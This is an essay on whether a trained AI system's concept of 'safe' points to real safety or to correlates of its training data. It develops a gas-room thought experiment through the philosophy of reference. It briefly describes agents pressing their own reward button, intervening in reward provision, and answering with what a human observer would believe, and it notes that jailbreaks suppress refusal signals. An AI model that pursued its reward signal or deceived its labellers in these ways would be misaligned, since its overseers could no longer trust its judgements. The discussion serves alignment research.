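# Learned safety concepts: pointers to the intended property or frozen copies of training correlates

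## What a trained concept of "safe" could apply to in new cases

A machine-learning system can learn to sort things into "safe" and "unsafe" without anyone defining the words. People label examples, and training adjusts the system until its labels agree with theirs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have not settled whether what the system learns is about safety in the sense the trainers had in mind.

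Semantic externalism, a long-debated view in the philosophy of language, holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms and say false things about them. If a trained system's concepts work this way, its concept of "safe" could refer to real safety even when the system misjudges a case. Otherwise, the system may have only a copy of whatever happened to accompany safety in its training examples, and that copy couldn't be wrong about anything.

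### A thousand rooms

Suppose an agent (a program that chooses actions) decides which rooms of a chemical plant people may enter. It trains on 1,000 rooms that an inspector has already checked with a gas meter and recorded as "safe" or "unsafe". For each room, the agent gets a camera image and a few other sensor readings, then approves or rejects the room. When it approves a room recorded as safe, it receives a reward, which is a number. The training procedure strengthens whatever in the agent led to higher rewards. The inspector is the *labeller*, the person or system whose judgements supply the labels or rewards.

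The inspector makes no mistakes. Of the 1,000 rooms, 500 contain a dangerous gas. In this plant, every room with the gas also has a yellow haze, and no other room does. By the end of training, the agent approves the 500 gas-free rooms and rejects the rest.

The agent now has a concept of "safe", in the modest sense that something in it sorts rooms and steers what it does next. The *content* of the concept is the condition a room has to meet to fall under it. Its *extension* is all the cases to which it correctly applies, including rooms nobody has built yet, and *reference* is the relation between the concept and the property it is about. At least four contents fit all 1,000 labels:

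- air that will not injure anyone;
- no yellow haze;
- what the inspector would judge safe;
- what this data set records as safe.

Air that causes no injury is the *target*, the property the trainers intend the concept to pick out. The absence of haze is a *correlate*, because it went with the target in training but can occur without it. The inspector's judgement and the record are also correlates, but more awkward ones, because the trainers used them to try to communicate the target.

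Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gives an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The trainers mean to teach the AI the concept of a strawberry, but the button presses also fit "whatever makes the second person think there is a strawberry" and "whatever ends with the button going down". A good plastic strawberry would satisfy both of these, and a small robot that runs over and presses the button would satisfy the second.

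Two papers examine in more detail how a trained concept of "safe" could apply to people's beliefs about safety, or to the recorded training signal, rather than to safety itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about it. A "direct translator" answers from what the AI has worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If the people who write the training answers never err, the two behave identically in training and get the same scores. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a similar argument about the recorded signal. An agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its trainers, and no observation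 can refute that.

The four possible contents of "safe" apply to different sets of new rooms. In the table's cases, the inspector still carries a gas meter, which works unless someone has tampered with it.

| New room | Air that will not injure anyone | No yellow haze | What the inspector would judge safe | What the data set records as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourless toxic gas | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
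| Harmless yellow dye in the air | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Gas and haze, but someone feeds the inspector a false picture and a false reading | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Gas and haze, the inspector notices, and someone alters the entry | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The data set has no entries for new rooms, so the last column assumes that inspections go on as before and add them. Read literally, the record content is a list of 1,000 rooms and doesn't apply to room 1,001. An agent with that concept would have memorised its lessons without generalising from them.

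### How many concepts fit

The four concepts are only a selection of those that fit the training labels. Two yes/no features, gas and haze, give four kinds of room. Training includes only rooms with both features or neither. Each of the other two kinds could be safe or unsafe, so 2² = 4 functions of gas and haze fit every label: a room is unsafe if it has gas, if it has haze, if it has either, or only if it has both. In general, if training covers k of N kinds of room, 2 to the power N − k functions fit. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 kinds. Gas and haze always occur together or not at all in training, so it can cover at most 512 of those kinds. That leaves at least 2⁵¹² functions, a number with 155 digits, and more rooms from the same plant would not reduce it below that.

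Nearly all of these functions are absurd patchworks that no learner would arrive at, so their number alone is not alarming. But with so many candidates, something other than the labels must determine which one is learned. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in *Magical Categories* (2008), arguing that the concept a learner settles on depends on how it generalises, that the *correct* concept depends on what the trainers wanted, and that neither is a property of the data. For an agent with a camera, "no yellow" is a very easy regularity to learn.

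That essay retells the story of a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network passed all its makers' tests but failed at the Pentagon, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days. The story may well be a fable, and the alignment wiki page *identifying ambiguous inductions* reverses the weather. The page adds that a person looking at the photographs might notice that the tanks and the weather coincided and ask which category was meant, whereas an agent that learns only from labels has no reason to ask.

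The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a learning problem *underspecified* when several features would each give perfect accuracy on the training set. When the cues agree throughout training, a learner has no information about which one the later task will need. Testing it on held-back rooms from the same plant does not help. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated this in systems for medical imaging, language processing and several other uses, where models that scored equally well on held-back data behaved very differently in deployment.

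Current language models have counterparts to the yellow haze. Developers sometimes train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to catch harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such probes on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and reported false alarms on 40 to 80% of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes did better than the best text-only classifier, but they still flagged 29 to 42% of the benign requests in a set written to sound dangerous.

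### Frozen copies and pointers

The four contents differ in what the concept is about. Concepts also differ in how they come to be about anything, and that difference determines whether the system can be wrong.

A *frozen copy* is a function f that takes x, everything the agent's sensors register about a room, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". It stays fixed after training, and its verdict is correct by definition, so the concept applies to a room exactly when f(x) is "safe". In the haze case, f might measure the yellow in the camera image and compare it with a threshold. If a yellow lamp then shines into clean air, f returns "unsafe". This is not an error by the concept's own standard, because the concept concerns only the image.

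A *pointer* is a rule R that takes the actual world, w, and returns a property, R(w). For example, the rule "free of whatever makes the air in the rooms marked unsafe harmful" returns "free of the gas" in the plant as described. The concept applies to a room exactly when the room has that property, whatever the sensors register. The system judges rooms by its current estimate of R(w), based on the evidence so far, because it does not have R(w) itself. If it estimates that the harm comes from the haze and approves a room full of colourless gas, it is wrong by the standard of its own concept.

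This definition is modeled on accounts of words like "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between the content of such a word and its *character*. Character is a function from contexts of use to contents, and content is a function from possible worlds to extensions. Barack Obama and John McCain follow the same rule when they say "I", but each refers to himself. A pointer also works in two steps. The world first determines a property, and the property then determines the set of rooms that have it. A frozen copy has the same content in every context, like a word whose character is a constant function.

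A concept can be a pointer and still pick out the wrong property. "Whatever the inspector would judge safe" can be a pointer, because what it applies to depends on facts outside the agent that the agent can be mistaken about. The same is true of a rule that refers to the record. A rule can also be too narrow. "Free of whatever makes the air in those rooms harmful" picks out only the absence of one gas, so a room with a leak of a second toxic gas would count as safe. To pick out the intended property, the rule would have to be something more like "the property that was the trainers' reason for marking rooms", which depends heavily on facts about the trainers.

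It is also hard in practice to tell a pointer from a frozen copy. At any given moment, a system with either one computes its verdict from x, and both systems may give the same verdicts. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence other than the verdicts.

### Three ways to tell them apart

One test is whether the system can count its own verdict as mistaken when nothing has malfunctioned. Any system can allow for a dirty lens or a faulty circuit. But suppose an agent sensed a room accurately, processed the input as usual and approved the room. An agent with a frozen copy cannot treat that approval as an error, because its only standard for being right is an accurate x and a properly computed f. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed designing systems that can recognize such errors, under the name "external reference semantics". According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*,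 a system whose top-level goals are correct by definition must regard any change to them as in conflict with those goals. If the goals are hypotheses about what its makers intended, they have probabilities and can turn out wrong or incomplete, so the system can regard a change as an improvement.

Another test is which evidence would change the verdict. Suppose the agent has a pointer and, after training, gives equal odds to "the gas does the harm" and "the haze does the harm". The 1,000 labels cannot shift those odds, because each label was equally likely on either hypothesis. Now a worker falls ill in a clear room, which is, say, 20 times as likely if the invisible gas does the harm. The odds move from 1:1 to 20:1, so the probability that the gas is to blame rises from 50% to about 95%, and the agent should start turning down clear rooms that it has not tested for gas. A frozen copy of "no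 yellow haze" would not change, because the worker's illness is not an input to f. The trainers could retrain the agent, but that would replace one function with another, and nothing in the old function would count as a reason for the new one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that acted much as a frozen copy would. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and kept receiving negative rewards, even though it could observe its past rewards. The training labels were correct, since the trainers had rewarded only the right order. The agent also still navigated around the obstacles very well, so it had not lost its competence.

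The kind of evidence that changes an agent's verdict also helps to identify what its concept of "safe" points to. If someone gives the inspector a false picture of the room, an agent whose concept points to harmful air should change its verdict when it learns about the trick. If the concept points to the inspector's judgement, the trick matters only if the inspector finds out, and if it points to the record, only the entry matters. This test has the limit that Cohen and colleagues identified. Evidence that reaches the agent as reward can never count against the hypothesis that reward was the goal. The sick worker is useful evidence only if the agent already treats injuries as relevant to what "safe" means.

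The remaining test is whether the concept's content changes when a hidden fact changes but the training data do not. A second plant could have the same gas and haze, but with the gas harmless and the haze harmful. If the 1,000 rooms look the same there, the sensors give the same readings and a careful inspector writes down the same labels, training produces an identical agent. The frozen copy "no yellow haze" means the same thing in both plants, but the pointer "free of whatever makes the air in those rooms harmful" means free of the gas in the first and free of the haze in the second. By the pointer's meaning, a clear room containing the gas is therefore unsafe in the first plant and safe in the second, even though the two identical agents give it the same verdict.

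These tests can give different results. A network whose parameters are fixed after training, and which cannot revise how it represents safety, fails the tests on mistakes and evidence. An externalist could still hold that its concept refers to the gas in one plant and the haze in the other, because of what was present during training, and therefore count the concept as a pointer whose errors only other people can detect and correct. Someone who thinks a concept's content depends only on what is inside the system would disagree. Observing the network will not settle the dispute, since both sides predict the same behaviour.

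### What a concept refers to, and what it makes the system do

The two plants show the difference between what an agent's concept refers to and what it makes the agent do, which discussions of learned goals often blur. The identical agents approve the same clear room. If their concepts refer to different things, one approval is a mistake and the other is not, but the difference in reference did not affect what either agent did.

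Philosophers raised this problem about people before anyone raised it about machines. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case, two exact duplicates on different planets behave alike but use "water" for different liquids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* presents Jerry Fodor's argument that such duplicates must share another kind of content, called "narrow" content, which causes their behaviour. Fodor reasoned that mental states cause behaviour through their content, that a thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like internally, and that duplicates are alike internally but can refer to different things. Tyler Burge objected to the second premise. He argued that we ordinarily identify causal powers relative to a normal environment, which is why a heart and an organ for pumping waste are different things even if a surgeon could swap them.

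The gas-room case doesn't require choosing between Fodor and Burge, because both can accept that the agent's internal state and sensor readings determine its next action. Referring to harmful gas therefore protects nobody by itself. It makes approving a poisonous room a mistake, but this affects later approvals only if the agent or the people around it detect the mistake and change the agent's estimate. An agent that refers to harmful gas but never revises its estimate will keep sending people into poisonous rooms that have no haze. Even an agent with a frozen copy of "no yellow haze" will do well as long as the haze and the gas occur together.

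An agent that classifies a situation correctly may still act wrongly. An agent in the chemical plant, for example, might classify a room as dangerous and still open the door. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three open-weight chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state in the direction that encodes harmfulness, the model treated harmless requests as harmful. Pushing it in the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

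Researchers can study the behaviour without taking a view on what a system's concepts refer to, and many do. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a system staying capable in a new setting while acting consistently with some goal other than the intended one. The system need not represent a goal internally. Suppose an agent skilfully finds and approves haze-free rooms full of colourless gas, when it could have checked for the gas. It has misgeneralized by this definition, whether its concept of "safe" was wrong about the gas or was never about gas.

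## How a word can refer to what its user cannot recognise

The idea that a concept can be wrong about a gas its owner cannot detect comes from work on ordinary words such as "water" and "gold". Well into the twentieth century, most philosophers of language held some version of the *description theory*, which says that a competent speaker associates a word with a description, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers", and the word refers to whatever fits it. People can still misapply a word through carelessness or bad light, but the standard for applying it is in their own minds. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts how thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke led many philosophers to drop the theory for *natural kind terms*, words for substances, species and the like.

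### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth in almost every respect. People there even speak English. But the liquid in their lakes, oceans and rain is a compound whose long formula Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

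Putnam then moved the story back to about 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin on Twin Earth has the same thoughts, feelings and interior monologue. Whatever Oscar believes about water, the twin believes about "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless already applied to H2O and the twin's to XYZ, although scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. The argument runs:

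1. Oscar and his twin are alike on the inside.
2. Their words have different extensions: H2O for Oscar, XYZ for the twin.
3. If what is inside a speaker fixed the extension of a word, speakers who were alike inside would have words with the same extension.
4. So what is inside a speaker does not fix the extension.

The conditional about fixing is true by the definition of "fix", so a critic must deny either that the twins are alike or that their words differ in extension.

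In a longer version, *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam specified how the twins are alike. They share every psychological state that does not presuppose the existence of anyone or anything besides the person in it. This excludes jealousy of a neighbour, which presupposes that the neighbour exists. But Oscar and his twin can't be exact physical copies, because a human body is more than half water and the twin's would be more than half XYZ.

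Putnam's elm case avoids this difficulty. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were the same. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because speakers who can tell the trees apart fix the word's extension. Suppose that people on Twin Earth have swapped the two words, and that Putnam has a twin there who matches him molecule for molecule. Nothing rules out such a twin, since human bodies contain no elm wood. The twin refers to beeches when he says "elm".

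Some people can recognise elms, but in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told H2O from XYZ. "Water" is therefore the better test of whether a word can refer to something that none of its users can recognise. The claim about extensions is also easiest to resist here, because "water" may have covered both liquids all along, with XYZ just another sort of water. John Searle, among others, found this more plausible.

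Putnam's defence started from how people teach the word "water". Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is water, meaning that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. This assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water", so the teacher takes the lesson back if it turns out to contain gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of investigation. A traveller in 1750 who called XYZ water would therefore have made a mistake that nobody at the time could have exposed.

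Two traditional assumptions are that knowing a meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines extension. If Putnam was right, they can't both be true. One way out is to treat "water" like "I", as a word with one meaning but different extensions for different speakers. Putnam disliked this because, if the Twin Earth word drifted in pronunciation until it became "quaxel", "water" and "quaxel" would have the same meaning while naming different liquids. It would also be hard to explain why one person's "elm" doesn't mean the same as another person's "beech". He preferred to say that the twins' words differ in meaning, and that meanings are therefore not in the head.

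### Kripke's chain

Kripke (1980) reached similar conclusions in *Naming and Necessity* by considering proper names. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel took the credit. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", people who use the name would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it clear that they would still be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. Some speakers can refer to a person without having any description that singles him out. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and cannot distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, can still use the name to refer to Feynman.

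On Kripke's account, reference begins with a naming, or *baptism*, as when parents name a baby or someone points at a star and names it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on in a chain, and each new user must intend it to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't have that intention, so the aardvark's name starts a new chain.

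A name's reference depends on the actual chain of speakers who passed it on, even if the person using it is mistaken about that chain. Kripke imagined someone who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but later believes the name came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. This speaker would still refer to the orator.

Kripke extended the account to kinds. He imagined a somewhat artificial baptism in which people point to some pieces of metal and use "gold" for the substance that almost all of them are made of. Yellowness helps people find more gold, but gold doesn't have to be yellow. If an optical illusion in mining regions had made a blue metal look yellow, people would discover that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold, and a reptile that looked just like a tiger would not be a tiger. Kripke thought this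 was true even before anyone had investigated the internal structure of tigers, so later biology corrected people's beliefs about tigers without changing the meaning of the word.

He called this a better picture rather than a theory because he had no complete set of conditions for reference. A chain leads from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to him. In Gareth Evans's well-known counterexample, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied it to the island. The name now refers to the island even though nobody in the chain meant to change its reference, so intending to preserve a name's reference is not enough to preserve it. A common repair is to make reference depend on what people keep dealing with when they use a word, as well as on the first naming.

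### What the argument needs

For a word to reach past what its users can recognise, the account seems to need three things:

- Speakers, or the people they got the word from, have had real contact with samples.
- The samples share a hidden nature.
- Speakers are disposed to withdraw the word from a case on learning that it lacks that nature.

The twins differ in their contact with samples, since Oscar has dealt only with H2O and his twin only with XYZ. This contact can be second-hand. Kripke pointed out that many people who talk about gold have seen little or none of it. But some words for natural kinds have no samples at all. Eighteenth-century chemists competently used and argued about the word "phlogiston", their name for a substance they thought burning things gave off, although no such substance existed. Besson, in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, argues that externalists cannot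 give such words a meaning. If that is right, contact with samples may explain how "water" got its extension, but it can't be what makes every word for a natural kind meaningful.

Speakers assume that their samples share a hidden nature, and they can be wrong. If a few of the original samples of gold turn out to be pyrites, people will discard them. If the samples turn out to be a real mixture, Kripke allowed that people might recognise two kinds of gold or give up the word. Jewellers, for example, still use "jade" for two chemically different minerals.

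The use of "water" is also more complicated than Putnam's story suggests. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water 83%, though tea presumably isn't water and salt water presumably is. *Water is not H2O* identifies an assumption behind the standard example, that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise match the kinds chemists recognise. Externalists rely on this assumption when they say science can discover what an everyday word applies to.

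Putnam later rejected some of Kripke's commitments about essences. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell argues that without those commitments Putnam can't support his own verdict on Twin Earth and loses any sufficiently general notion of what makes two samples the same substance.

Putnam used a story about Archimedes to argue that speakers are disposed to withdraw a word they have misapplied. Archimedes would have called a piece of metal gold if no test in ancient Greece could tell it from gold, even if it wasn't gold. But if modern chemists had let him watch the piece separate into two metals when melted, or vaporise at the wrong temperature, he would have come to suspect that it wasn't gold. Putnam had no doubt that Archimedes would have agreed with the chemists if they had then explained the metal's structure to him. On this view, Archimedes' own standard for gold went beyond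 the tests available to him, and he was wrong by that standard when he called the piece gold.

An opponent might reply that Archimedes could have said that the metal passes the tests and that this is enough to make it gold. Putnam admitted that nobody can be certain about ancient Greek, but he thought there could be no serious doubt about present-day English. Experimenters have since tested this claim about what English speakers would do.

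### The qua problem

Even with good samples and a willing speaker, contact alone doesn't determine which kind the word names, because each sample belongs to several kinds. The stuff in Putnam's glass is water, but it is also a liquid, a hydrogen compound and something people can drink. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the sample could fix the word's reference as water, as a liquid or as a drink.

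More sample tigers can exclude meanings that are too narrow, but not ones that are too broad. A female tiger excludes "male tiger", and a Siberian tiger excludes "Bengal tiger", but no number of tigers excludes "mammal", because every tiger is a mammal. To exclude "mammal", the teacher has to point to another mammal, such as a horse, and say that it is not a tiger.

Putnam's account partly answers this. His teacher says "this *liquid* is water", and the learner can tell from the word "liquid", which Putnam called a marker, what sort of sameness to look for. Kripke's baptism of gold uses "substance" in the same way. But a marker is a piece of description, so reference no longer depends on contact alone. Markers also don't fully settle what counts as the same liquid. Putnam took samples to be the same liquid if they have the same important physical properties, and nothing in the glass of water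 determines which properties are important.

Heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier form called deuterium, illustrates the difficulty. It looks like ordinary water, but animals that drink little else die. In nature about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so the samples of 1750 contained traces of it, but these did not indicate whether pure heavy water would count as water. Joseph LaPorte imagined a Deuterium Earth with an ocean of heavy water, and concluded that people did not *discover* that it is a kind of water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi, 2012) describes his account and disputes it. If the earlier use of the word left the matter open, chemists settled it by a decision. Some philosophers accept this and say that later decisions help determine what a word referred to earlier. A drawback of this view is that it makes what Oscar meant in 1750 depend partly on chemists who had not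 yet been born.

### What people say about Twin Earth

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested whether people share Putnam's verdict. They recruited 600 people online, gave each one a story about water, gold or tigers on Twin Earth, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. In half of the stories the thing looked and behaved just like the familiar kind but had a different underlying structure. In the rest it differed in appearance as well. Participants chose between three statements: that it is a member of the kind, that it is not, or that there is a sense in which it is but, ultimately, also a sense in which it is not truly one. When the appearance was the same, they answered as follows:

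| | In one sense yes, in another no | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the people who read about a liquid that looked like water but had a different hidden nature said that it simply was not water, the answer most philosophers had taken for granted. When the liquid also looked different and wasn't drinkable, 81% said this, so appearance mattered. But 79% of those who read about the lookalike liquid chose a statement implying that it isn't water in at least some sense. For gold, the figure was 94%. Hidden nature therefore matters to most people, but many of them don't think it settles the question alone.

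In a second version, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for "there is a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there is a sense in which it is not truly one", both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues think the best explanation is that people have two criteria for such words, one based on deep causal properties and the other on appearance. They concede that the data might also fit a single criterion with borderline cases, just as someone might say that a man of 5 feet 11 is tall in one sense but not in another.

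Context also shifted the answers. Among 456 people, those who read about a rule for university science tests were less willing to call the lookalike "water", "gold" or a "tiger" than those who read about a town ordinance. The same pattern appeared with genetically modified salmon, in an online sample of 150 and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 4 to 7% of the variation in each experiment. The salmon story is also leading, because it states that the difference is immaterial for any purpose except scientific classification.

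Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), ran three experiments and likewise found that speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. Participants' judgements were graded, in proportion to how closely a new sample resembled the familiar ones. This fits poorly with Putnam's view that a sample either is or is not the same liquid, and equally poorly with the view that appearance decides whether it is.

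It is hard to say how much this damages externalism because, as Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, it is far from clear what kind of variation in people's use of a word would count against it. Externalists need speakers to sometimes let a thing's hidden nature overrule their first impressions, and most participants did. They don't need every speaker to settle a dispute about swimming pools that way. But the results count against Putnam's confidence that English speakers all use "water" in one way, and they suggest that a word can refer by hidden nature for some purposes and by appearance for others.

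### The descriptivist reply

A disposition to withdraw a word is something inside the speaker, and philosophers who think descriptions determine what a word refers to have based their reply on this. They say Oscar and his twin do share a description: "the liquid that has the same nature as the clear, drinkable stuff in the lakes around here". H2O fits it on Earth, and XYZ fits it on Twin Earth. Tobia and colleagues note that the philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson agree with Putnam that "water" refers to H2O, but explain this by the word's descriptive content.

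Chalmers works this out in a *two-dimensional* semantics, so called because a word's extension depends on two things: which world the speakers actually live in, and which world they are describing. Call these a and w. Let F(a, w) be whatever in w is the same liquid as the clear, drinkable stuff in the lakes of a. For "water" this gives:

| | Describing a world with H2O in the lakes | Describing a world with XYZ in the lakes |
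|---|---|---|
| Speakers actually live with H2O | only H2O is water | only H2O is water, so those lakes contain none |
| Speakers actually live with XYZ | only XYZ is water, so those lakes contain none | only XYZ is water |

Chalmers calls the function from a to F(a, a) the *primary intension*. It gives H2O if the lakes actually contain H2O and XYZ if they contain XYZ, and the twins share it. The *secondary intension* keeps a fixed at the speaker's own world and varies only w, so in every world it gives H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his twin. Putnam had considered the two functions as rival theories of "water" and chosen the second, but two-dimensionalists keep both.

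The scheme explains why it seems true that water might have turned out to be XYZ even though, if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything except H2O. On the two-dimensional view, "might have turned out" is about the primary intension and "could have been" is about the secondary one. Kripke handled such cases without a second intension. He said that, strictly speaking, gold could not have turned out to be a compound, and that people who say it could have mean that there could have been a compound with all the properties they originally knew gold to have.

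The reply is weakest for speakers who know almost nothing about the person they name. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist doesn't seem to have a description that would pick him out in any world. A descriptivist can offer "the person called Feynman by those I got the name from", but Kripke's "Cicero" case shows that this kind of description can fail when speakers misremember their source. "Whoever stands at the start of the chain that actually led to me" works better, but it is Kripke's own account restated as a description. Kripke credited Robert Nozick with the general point that if any theory can state the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference, then whatever a name refers to will trivially fit the description "the thing that meets those conditions". Kripke answered that such a description would be completely different in kind from those earlier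 description theorists had proposed.

Philosophers still disagree about whether speakers can discover, by reflection, the rule that fixes what their own kind concepts refer to. Many think they can't. Haukioja questions this in *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, while accepting that it is up to science to discover the essences of the kinds. Both sides agree about error. Chalmers and Putnam both hold that a traveller in 1750 who called XYZ water was wrong because of something outside the traveller's head.

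### The gas rooms again

The agent in the chemical plant meets some of Putnam and Kripke's conditions better than others. It has had contact with samples, since 500 of its training rooms contained the gas, although it may have registered the gas only through the inspector's labels. Those rooms share a hidden nature, but they also share the haze, and the label "unsafe" has no accompanying marker like "liquid" from which the agent could learn what sort of sameness matters.

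That leaves the disposition to withdraw the word. Archimedes could be wrong about his metal because he would have changed his mind if he had seen how it behaved. An agent that takes back its approval of the clear room when it learns about the sick worker is in a similar position. An agent that can no longer learn is in that position only if other people can have the disposition on its behalf, as botanists did for Putnam with the word "elm".

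## Deferential concepts, and whether a trained model can have them

Putnam called this arrangement the *division of linguistic labour*. Anyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but most people never learn to tell gold from other metals, because they can rely on the few who know how. Ordinary speakers need more skill for some words than for others. Putnam thought English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards to count as knowing the word "tiger", but nobody expects them to tell elms from beeches.

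A *deferential concept* is one whose content comes from people who know better how to apply it. A trained system with such a concept could refer to safety while being quite bad at recognising it, provided it had the right relation to people who recognise it better. Philosophers disagree about what that relation is, and on some accounts it is much harder for a machine to have than on others.

### Arthritis in the thigh

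Tyler Burge gave the standard example in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man, whom later writers call Bert, has arthritis and believes many true things about it. He becomes convinced that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Bert accepts the correction. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis.

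Burge then kept Bert's body and inner life exactly the same but supposed that the doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople around him use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In this community, Bert says the same words to his doctor and is right. Burge thought that Bert probably has no beliefs about arthritis there, only beliefs about the wider condition. The content of Bert's thoughts therefore depends partly on how other people use a word.

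Burge's thought experiment changes only how the community uses a word, without changing the liquid in the lakes as Twin Earth does. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a hidden nature like H2O, and he also applied it to sofas and contracts. This makes it a better model for "safe", since safe things may have nothing like a chemical structure in common.

Many philosophers have taken Bert's readiness to accept correction as the key to the case. As *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) retells it, we are justified in crediting Bert with a belief about arthritis partly because he would accept correction if his doctor or a dictionary told him that arthritis affects only joints.

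### Recanati's deferential operator

Recanati (2000) gives the most exact account of borrowed content in *Deferential Concepts*. He considers a patient who knows even less than Bert. Her doctor tells her that she has arthritis, and she tells her husband "I have arthritis" without any idea what arthritis is. Recanati thinks she believes exactly what the doctor believes, but through a different concept, rather than believing only that she has some ailment called "arthritis".

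He writes this concept as Rₓ(σ), where σ is a public symbol, such as a word, and x is a competent user of it. R works like quotation marks in thought. The operator takes the symbol and the user, and returns a concept with the content that the symbol has for that user. In Kaplan's terms, the concept's character is "whatever x means by σ", and its content is what x actually means by σ. The patient's concept is R_doctor("arthritis"), and its content is arthritis.

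In the chemical plant, the agent's concept would be R_inspector("safe"). The agent picks up the symbol from the labels, and the context supplies the inspector as x. For the inspector, "safe" means air that will not injure anyone, so the agent's concept has the same content, even if the agent can detect only haze.

R_inspector("safe") picks out what meets the inspector's standard of safety, which can differ from what the inspector would judge safe. Suppose a room contains a second toxic gas that the inspector's meter doesn't register, and the inspector approves the room. The room still doesn't fall under R_inspector("safe"), because the inspector has made a mistake by the inspector's own standard, and the agent has borrowed that standard rather than the inspector's judgement.

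R_inspector("safe") also does not mean "the property called 'safe'". If inspectors had used the word for rooms with a fire door, that description would have picked out rooms with fire doors. Recanati makes the same point about elms. In a world where people call beeches "elms", the description "tree called an elm" picks out beeches. On his account, the mention of the word belongs only to the concept's character. The concept's content depends on what people actually meant by the word where the speaker acquired it, and stays the same when the speaker describes other possible worlds.

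Recanati's *Groundedness Thesis* holds that a deferential use of a word works only if someone at the end of the chain uses the word without deferring. If everyone deferred about "elm", the word would not name any particular kind of tree. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield imagined a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon were "alpha-enlightened", although nobody, including the guru, understands the phrase. The members defer to others, but the phrase has no meaning for them to borrow. A model that learned "safe" from the outputs of a second model, which had learned it from a third, would be in the same position unless the chain eventually reached someone who understood the word.

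The person at the end of the chain doesn't have to know the underlying science. Recanati distinguishes people who can't pick out elms from people who can recognise water but would need a chemist to tell it from XYZ. Only the first group borrow their concept. By this standard, the inspector has to know what "safe" means, but not why the gas is harmful.

### When the expert is wrong about the word

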